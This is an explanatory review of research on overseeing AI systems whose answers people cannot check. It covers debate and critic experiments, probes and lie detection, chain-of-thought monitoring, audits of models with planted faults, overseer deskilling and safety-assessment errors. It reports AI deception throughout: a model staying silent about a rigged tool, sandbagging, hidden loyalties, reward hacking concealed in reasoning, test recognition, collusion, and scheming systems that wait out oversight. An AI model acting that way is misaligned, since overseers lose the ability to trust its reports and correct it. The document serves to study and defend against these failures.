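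Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than before. When the solver had to write its work in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The second result suggests that small steps alone may not make an argument easier to judge, though the experiment tested a formatting rule, not a protocol in which somebody challenges a step.

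Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the true verdicts. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. So a better-informed critic would not have been enough in this setting, because the judge was hard to convince or too inconsistent to learn from.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated debate training more cheaply. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took over 50,000 model calls and cost about $500. It then simulated a trained debater by choosing the arguments the judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Selecting the most effective critiques, however, produced no clear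 further gain.

This suggests that an ordinary critic is enough and there is no need to train one. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary runs in which a critic that did not learn gave no improvement. The difference may come from how long the solver is optimized against the critic. Arcadia Alignment picked the best of up to 20 solutions to one question at a time, so the solver could not learn a trick on one question and reuse it on others. A solver in real training has thousands of chances to find what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions, and it does not regard the matter as settled.

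### Why the results differ

Debate looks more effective when the story is hidden from the judge, because each debater then has something to reveal, and one genuine quotation can tell the judge a great deal. When the judge can already see the whole problem, the debaters have to help it reason, which is harder. Their help may also be useless if the judge does not need it or cannot follow it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. Their human judges do not fit this pattern well, since the gap was probably largest for them and they still benefited, but people and small language models may be weak in different ways.

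The choice of comparison matters just as much. A judge who always believes the consultant would score 50% if the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, but 80% if the consultant chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time. Debate would have to beat the higher score in the second case. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer choose, so the gains in their three successful pairings are harder to dismiss than a similar gain over a consultant with an assigned side.

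The studies also measure different things. Carro and colleagues test whether a judge reaches the right verdict today, while Kenton and colleagues test whether a solver improves over many rounds of training. This may explain why rebuttals helped in one experiment but not in another. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit with their usual judge, but when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words, the critic began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Allowing the solver a rebuttal then brought accuracy nearly back to the stronger judge's level.

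Current evidence favours adding a critic when the answers resemble mathematics or code, as long as someone has confirmed that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. For human judges, the evidence supports debate more than a single persuasive adviser, but nobody has yet tested whether this advantage lasts through long training on human verdicts.

### What known answers leave untested

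Every one of these experiments needed an answer key, which the researchers used to adjust the experiment as well as to mark answers. Kenton and colleagues, for example, added word limits after seeing accuracy collapse without them. If a council trained a system to write flood reports using debates with no such limit, it would see the critic win more and more often, and might conclude that the critic was getting better at finding faults. To choose the limit properly, somebody would have to know which reports were right.

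When a question has a known answer, an honest debater can also point to facts that the judge can check. In mathematics, for example, a judge can recompute a false step, however persuasively it is presented. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones when the question involves values or has no agreed standard. Even in mathematics, they scored only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as a success.

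The experiments also assume that both debaters try to win. Two systems with a shared aim could instead collude by withholding objections that would hinder it, and the judge would never hear them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives no accurate signal in that case. They hope to start from models that do not collude and to train them without ever rewarding collusion. Accuracy on competition problems cannot confirm that this has worked, because such problems give the models little reason to collude.

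Kenton and colleagues propose extending the tests to tasks that are harder to score by using a stronger AI judge's verdicts in place of known answers. This would measure how closely a weak judge with a critic matches a strong one. If both judges preferred confident reports to cautious ones, they would agree, and the test would count their shared mistake as accuracy.

Sandwiching with real experts avoids this for any task that experts can still do. The council could hire engineers to plant errors in old flood reports, let an AI critic examine the reports, and count how many errors the councillors caught with and without its help. If the critic did not help, the council would have good reason not to rely on it for new reports. If it did, the council would know that councillors could, with its help, catch the kinds of error that engineers thought to plant.

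## Inspecting the system when its answer cannot be checked

The council can test its councillors on old flood reports because engineers planted errors in them and know what those errors are. When no engineer can check a new report, the council can still examine the system that wrote it, because a model's internal activity may contain a fact that its answer leaves out.

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic had the model use a code tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, so a user would have assumed the tool had worked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. The translation of the model's activity as it answered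 referred to an incorrect result and to deception. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had probably not planned to deceive anyone.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes images from a camera in the vault and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, so they watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the video still shows the diamond.

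Some plans would stop a thief, while others would let the thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the video looked just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so its calculations probably include, somewhere, the fact that the diamond is gone.

An obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an added component that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for training only in scenarios simple enough for them to understand. Two different reporters would fit those answers: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe.

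In the simple scenarios the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when the tampering would fool a person, and nobody can label those cases. If people mislabel even one scenario, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses pairs of imaginary worlds. The video is identical in both, but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both worlds, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might also earn that reward by responding to some other difference between the worlds. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. This too depends on the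 model extrapolating correctly to cases that nobody can label.

### Reading internal activations

The ambiguity in the hypothetical vault also arises in real measurements. A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to those numbers to predict a fact, such as whether a statement is true. They usually evaluate it by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

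In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted on those cases could be tracking either. When Jayabahu applied such a probe to the rival cases, its AUROC was 0.006, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. An auditor might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth. But a probe fitted on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations. Fitting that second probe required correct labels for cases in which the model was deceiving someone, and nobody has such labels for the vault.

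Two results from 2026 conflict on whether probes can detect lies that a model was trained to tell. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. One, for example, uses feminine forms when translating a user's words into French but denies having any idea of the user's gender. The researchers tested two kinds of probe and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no replies. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. All three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were merely instructed to lie.

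Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, fitted more flexible probes to 163,016 labelled transcripts. In one test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one was lying, so a reader could not have told from the text which one it was. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. This suggests that the information was in the activations and that earlier probes were too crude to find it. But the researchers knew which goal to ask about, because it was in the model's training.

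If lies were rare, most of even this probe's alarms would be false, just as most of the attempts the programming grader accepted were wrong. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of the alarms would be genuine. Reducing false alarms can make a probe miss many more cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that allowed them on 1%.

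A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, but the method that exposed the rigged tool, a natural language autoencoder, doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. Such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned that it might be in a test.

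The descriptions also contain made-up details, such as the words "Wearing my white jacket" attributed to a text that did not include them. A reader can check claims about the text but not claims about the model's reasoning, so the researchers put more trust in broad themes that recur over several words than in single details. They also try to confirm each finding by another method.

### Reading the written reasoning

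Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can read it for signs of a problem. This requires no access to the model's activations. On Cooney and colleagues' 13 models, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, much better than the probes.

That figure is partly an artefact of how the test models were chosen. To test a lie detector, researchers have to know what a model believes, which itself requires a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues solved this by using only models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured a judge who reads the reasoning. They conclude that no current detector can support a claim such as "this model does not have that goal" with 95% confidence, though a moderately good one could still help as one tool among several.

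Readable reasoning can also be a poor account of how a model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models that reach the right answer to a school mathematics problem after writing an invalid derivation. It also cites 2025 work in which developers penalised bad reasoning during training. The reasoning came to look harmless, but the reward hacking continued. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence therefore have a reason not to train on it.

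Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that a reasoning trace can be useful to a monitor even when the mechanism behind the output is not understood, and that understanding the mechanism does not guarantee a useful trace. In a study of security flaws, they found relevant information in the activations and evidence that it affected the output, yet a monitor given the correct answer did no better than always giving the most common verdict. In a second study, they gave models hints from a supposed authority. A monitor could tell when a hint had changed the answer, but seven analyses of the models' internals revealed no compact mechanism behind the change.

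### Testing behaviour

A behavioural audit puts a model in many situations and records what it does. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) automates this with three models. One writes a scenario, the target model attempts the task, and a third judges whether the behaviour being tested for occurred. The audit reproduced four behaviours from a real incident, and the rarest took far more trials than the others.

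More trials do not help if none of them contains the circumstances that trigger the behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested audits on models that researchers had trained to favour a particular party in a narrow set of situations. Auditors could detect the loyalty only if they knew whom the model favoured. Otherwise, five techniques detected it 0% of the time, even when the auditors knew what would activate it.

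A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The signs of recognition in Claude's activations make its good behaviour on those tests weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, though they do not show that its behaviour changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs tended to become less common when they rewrote the test prompts to look more like real requests.

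### Planting a fault and looking for it

Researchers can measure how well auditors find faults by planting one in a model without telling them what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

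AI agents later audited that model, but they depended on access to its training data, a requirement that would have seriously limited an outside auditor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the data identified the model's aim in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could read its activations as text, and in under 3% with other tools.

People did worse in a harder audit by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, which means concealing their ability on some tests, and three had only harmless oddities. After 160 hours of combined work, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another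 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

The extra training was more useful as a remedy. A single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The experiment involved five models and one team, so it cannot establish how often such audits fail in general.

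Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 faults, such as inventing academic citations or deferring to users who are wrong, and not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the fault.

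| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from a general automated audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a change to the activations meant to make replies more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse. It followed false leads, underused good tools, or misread what it saw. For example, transcripts of one model clearly showed it growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery and missed the fault. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over conversation alone.

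These rates may not hold for faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves traces that may make a planted fault easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Taylor and colleagues note that their models might be harder to catch than models that picked up the fault by accident, because theirs did not have to reason about it in writing. In audits of planted medical biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that an auditor without access to a model's internals tended to do better when the model stated its bias more readily, with a correlation of 0.79.

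### Whether these checks will last

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how all these kinds of evidence could deteriorate. UK AISI published the report in May 2026, after interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing methods largely work on today's systems but rely on properties that later systems may lack, including reasoning in text, a limited ability to game tests, and internal representations that people can interpret.

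The experts disagreed about whether models' reasoning will stay readable. A model with a latent reasoning architecture carries out its intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of text. Such models could be cheaper to run, but if they replaced current ones, overseers would lose one of their strongest sources of evidence. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested how much of that evidence monitors could recover. Researchers gave models a hint and asked monitors to detect whether the answer relied on it. Training the monitors on text versions of the hidden steps made up for the loss in mathematics, but not in general question answering.

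The AISI report recommends keeping reasoning in text where possible, and excluding the most informative sources of evidence from training so that they remain an independent check. It also recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on and keep measuring them. Jordan Taylor, its lead author, thinks that people can usually catch current models that misbehave deliberately, but that it is much harder to find a fault the model cannot report, such as bad behaviour that appears only under an isolated trigger.

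### Training assistants to inspect other models

The research organisation Transluce proposes training AI assistants specifically for this work. A prompt that makes a model misbehave is hard to find but easy to confirm, so the assistant can learn from its successes. Transluce has also trained a small model to describe what individual parts of a network respond to, and scored each description by how well it predicted the network's activity. It did better than GPT-4, which was probably about ten times its size or more. If that holds more widely, people would not need the most powerful AI system to inspect the others.

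Critics reply that somebody then has to supervise the assistant. Its training may reward explanations that merely sound right to an AI judge, and a more capable target could learn to deceive the assistant, especially if developers train the target on the assistant's verdicts. Transluce answers that it scores descriptions against measured activity, and that small, specialised models are less likely to develop strange properties. It concedes that the scoring could still be gamed to some extent.

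Both replies are strongest when the assistant finds something, because anyone can run the prompt it returns and see the result. If it returns nothing after a week of searching, people would have to audit the assistant before treating that as evidence that the model is safe.

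## Keeping people able to understand and answer for the work

People can audit an AI assistant, or anything an AI system produces, only while they have the time and skill to do it. They can lose either long before the work becomes too hard for experts. A reviewer who could understand any single page may not have time to read a thousand, and may approve them unread. After a few years of this, the reviewer may also lose the skill to check the work.

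### How automation affects skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of industrial plants and aircraft lose skill when their work is automated. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so a once experienced operator may be a beginner again when something goes wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm cannot do that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

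Watching is hard too, since even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task" when a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, since the person watching then has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept.

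In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where the study took place, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

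The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four people who let it do everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the two who asked questions may simply have been more curious.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not measure lasting skill. It also tested how much people had learned, not how much they had forgotten, so it supports Bainbridge's concern about later operators more than the claim that experts lose their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds a similar pattern across controlled studies, in which AI often improves immediate performance while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how people use it. The paper does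 not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because nobody has measured that.

Some people do learn with AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond them. A survey cannot show whether they could now do that work without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site where nothing stops people using AI, and linked them to the entry lists of two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to practise and excluding those who used it instead of practising, even though both groups could produce the same work on the practice site.

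### More code for each reviewer

The growth in the volume of code is easier to measure. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite the three laboratories' figures of 75% or more for AI-written code, also studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code a quarter in the first period and about 17,700 in the second.

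People still formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, but by June 2026 they made 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. For changes with traces of AI, comments per thousand lines were at 36% of that same early 2024 level. Review was weakest for accounts that submit changes in bulk, where the share of changes reviewed fell from about half to below 30%.

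Reviewers may be working as hard as ever. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line attracts 46% as many comments, they still receive about 1.3 times as many comments as before. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover somewhat different groups. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code is cleaner, or that automated reviewers now catch problems people used to catch. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a sign of reduced attention, not proof of it. They also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote of barely looking at raw code any more.

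The number of reviewers an organisation needs depends partly on how easily it can pick out a system's mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems answer questions about patients' records and calculated how many answers people would have to review for the system and reviewers together to be 76% reliable. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

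### Agents that wear out their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the usual design of AI agents makes both problems worse. An agent carries out many steps and occasionally stops to ask its user for permission. The user must judge each request as an expert would while following a long, fast-moving record of plans and actions. Many users soon approve requests by habit. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

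Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train on users' approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's approval counts as much as an alert one's. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would give the next user less to examine. Nobody has shown the whole loop, but Wen and colleagues demonstrated part of it. They trained a model on stand-ins for human approval, and its wrong answers became more convincing to people who were short of time.

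They group their remedies into six kinds:

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The overseer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. |
| Better-placed decisions | The agent works within set limits and presents related actions together for review. |
| Monitoring | Managers check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors to see if overseers catch them. |
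| Training | Overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. |
| Workload | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs. |
| Role design | Overseers know the subject, gain nothing from approving and have no volume targets. |

Bainbridge had already suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. But as in her example of the log, steps added to make people think can become routine. Someone asked "what evidence would change your mind?" may think about it the first time and give a stock answer the fiftieth. She also advised against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry a similar risk, although an overseer who approves everything may need to trust the system a little less.

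Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people can game the measures. For example, an overseer whose manager tracks review times can leave a window open while doing something else. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The remedies draw on research into AI and earlier kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested them together.

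### What overseers need and what the law requires

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out conditions for effective oversight, developed from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer must receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a useful action must still be possible. For example, a radiologist might spot an AI tool's mistake on a head scan too late to help the patient because the surgeon has already started operating.

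Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight into layers. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for errors that build up over many scans, and a compliance officer enforces the hospital's legal duties. Some faults, such as worse results for one group of patients, show up only in the combined figures. When Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme to a hiring system, they found that it had two official overseers and that there was a risk neither would take responsibility.

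Real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents, and developers may have to build in limits beforehand. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency switches and rollbacks may not work when agents take irreversible actions, and close supervision can cancel out the benefit of having an agent work alone.

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, including ones used in employment, education and migration. Article 14, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.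 For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them after delays to the technical standards and national arrangements that companies need to comply. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

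Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can understand them, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it is vague about how deep that understanding must be. Being aware of automation bias is also much easier than resisting it.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly, starting with the laboratories that build the most capable AI. Their procedure resembles an oral examination:

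1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how a model is trained. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that is producing more code while reviewers comment less.
2. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.
3. For perhaps 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what they made, why they made it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. At least one of them has to be able to answer on each important point.
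4. The auditors grade the answers by tier. They expect deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field knows.
5. A failure pauses development of the contribution and any release that depends on it until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its permission to release anything.

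In one invented case, a team's program tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says the program excludes any test run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore come first, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, even though the code had passed its automatic tests and somebody had reviewed every change.

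In a second case, an engineer cannot explain a six-point swing in a test result and, when questioned, admits having no good reason to discard the first run. The engineer passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit tests whether people understand their work, not their scientific judgement.

The auditors can examine only a sample. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. For a pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time (roughly 7 per audit), not counting the work of giving auditors access and training. That is a small burden on a large laboratory, but it uses a lot of scarce expertise. No laboratory has run the pilot yet.

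Teams might cram before the meeting or rehearse answers that an AI wrote for them. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and the rules forbid punishing individuals, to make it safer to admit ignorance. But a failed audit can delay a product, and colleagues will know whose work delayed it. Auditors may also go easy on a laboratory that pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the laboratory does not choose. Those outsiders would need the same skills as the people they examine, and would have to maintain those skills in the same way.

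### When a reliable check is enough

Approval without understanding can be meaningful where a reliable verifier exists, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far in calling it meaningless. Anyone can accept the factors of RSA-896 without knowing how the software found them, and mathematicians can rely on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they can follow it. Somebody still has to understand the statement and the checker. The company that forgot to require its sorting program to keep every entry needed a person who understood sorting, even if its proof was sound.

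Most software has no such verifier. Its tests cover only what somebody thought to test, as with the program that could promote an unfinished run. Software also needs further work after it passes its tests, unlike a proof, which is finished once it passes a sound check. People have to repair the software, adapt it and notice when a new use falls outside what the tests covered. They most need to understand the work where they may have to take over, as Bainbridge's operators did.

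### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. The Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

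Amodei told critics that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

There is a serious case for handing over some decisions. If a system is right more often than the person overseeing it, overriding it without good evidence will usually make things worse, and Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce errors and bias. But somebody first has to establish that the system is right more often. People can count crashes to judge a driving system, but they disagree about what would count as being right about how to run a society, so no track record could show that a system is better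 at it. This is a good reason to take Amodei's distinction seriously.

The distinction is harder to apply to work that lies between the two. Writing a flood report for a council is a task, but the report may determine which streets flood. If no councillor or engineer can judge the report, the system has in effect made the decision, even though the council still votes and nobody agreed to hand the decision over. To keep a real choice, the council could have its engineers regularly draw up a smaller flood plan without AI, so that it still employs somebody who can find faults in the system's larger one.

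## Deciding whether the evidence justifies relying on the system

When the council votes on its flood barrier, it may have plenty of evidence about the system that wrote the report. It might know how many planted errors the councillors caught, what an audit of the model found, and whether the engineers' smaller plan agrees with the larger one. Someone then has to combine this evidence into a yes or no decision, which can be wrong even if each piece is sound.

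Bowkis and colleagues examine a harder case, in which an AI laboratory uses AI agents to research whether its next system is safe to release. They argue that even if the agents do not sabotage the work, the laboratory could end up confident in a disastrously wrong answer.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In their account, research tasks lie on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as checking whether a proof is valid, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a paper's results imply, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even without an exact definition of what a bus looks like. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgement is also systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists,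 for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium they thought carried light, without good evidence.

The fuzzy task that matters most to Bowkis and colleagues is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment could be a formal report or one person's opinion. It should be calibrated, so that about one in 100 systems with an estimated risk of 1% is scheming. To produce it, researchers must judge how much they can infer from proxies, such as honesty tests and probes, about a property that nobody can safely measure directly, and combine many results that may share the same faults.

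Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-produced research may be harder to spot than errors in human research:

1. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
2. AI systems make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
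3. Copies of a model share weights, training data and training methods, so they tend to make the same errors.
4. Agents produce far more research, which puts reviewers under pressure and leaves more room for hidden connections between results.
5. Some arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Wen and colleagues measured something close to the first reason when they found that training made models' wrong answers more convincing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI systems can produce arguments people cannot yet follow. But Lean could check that proof, and no such checker exists for an argument that a system is safe.

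### When mistakes do not correct themselves

Repeated testing eventually corrected physicists' belief in the aether, which they gave up after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory. Bowkis and colleagues point out that testing works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test.

If a safety assessment is too optimistic, they warn, the first clear sign of the mistake could be a catastrophe. A laboratory that is too pessimistic holds back a safe system and never learns of the mistake. Even a first year without incident would not settle whether a system is safe, because a scheming system might have reason to wait.

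Trial and error works for faults that appear early and do little damage, like the guessed passwords that Anthropic's staff noticed in training. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often write down what they intend to do. Their argument applies to later systems whose misbehaviour is no longer easy to catch, and a laboratory might not notice the change.

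### Five checks with one blind spot

Suppose a laboratory runs five checks on a system, and each would miss a serious fault 20% of the time. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one blind spot that all five share. Perhaps they all fail when the model recognises that it is in a test. Then 10% of faults fall in the blind spot, and every check misses them. For the other 90%, each check has a 0.1/0.9 chance of missing the fault, or about 11%. The chance that all five miss it is now

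0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1/0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002

or about 10%. That is more than 300 times the earlier figure, although each check on its own is exactly as good as before.

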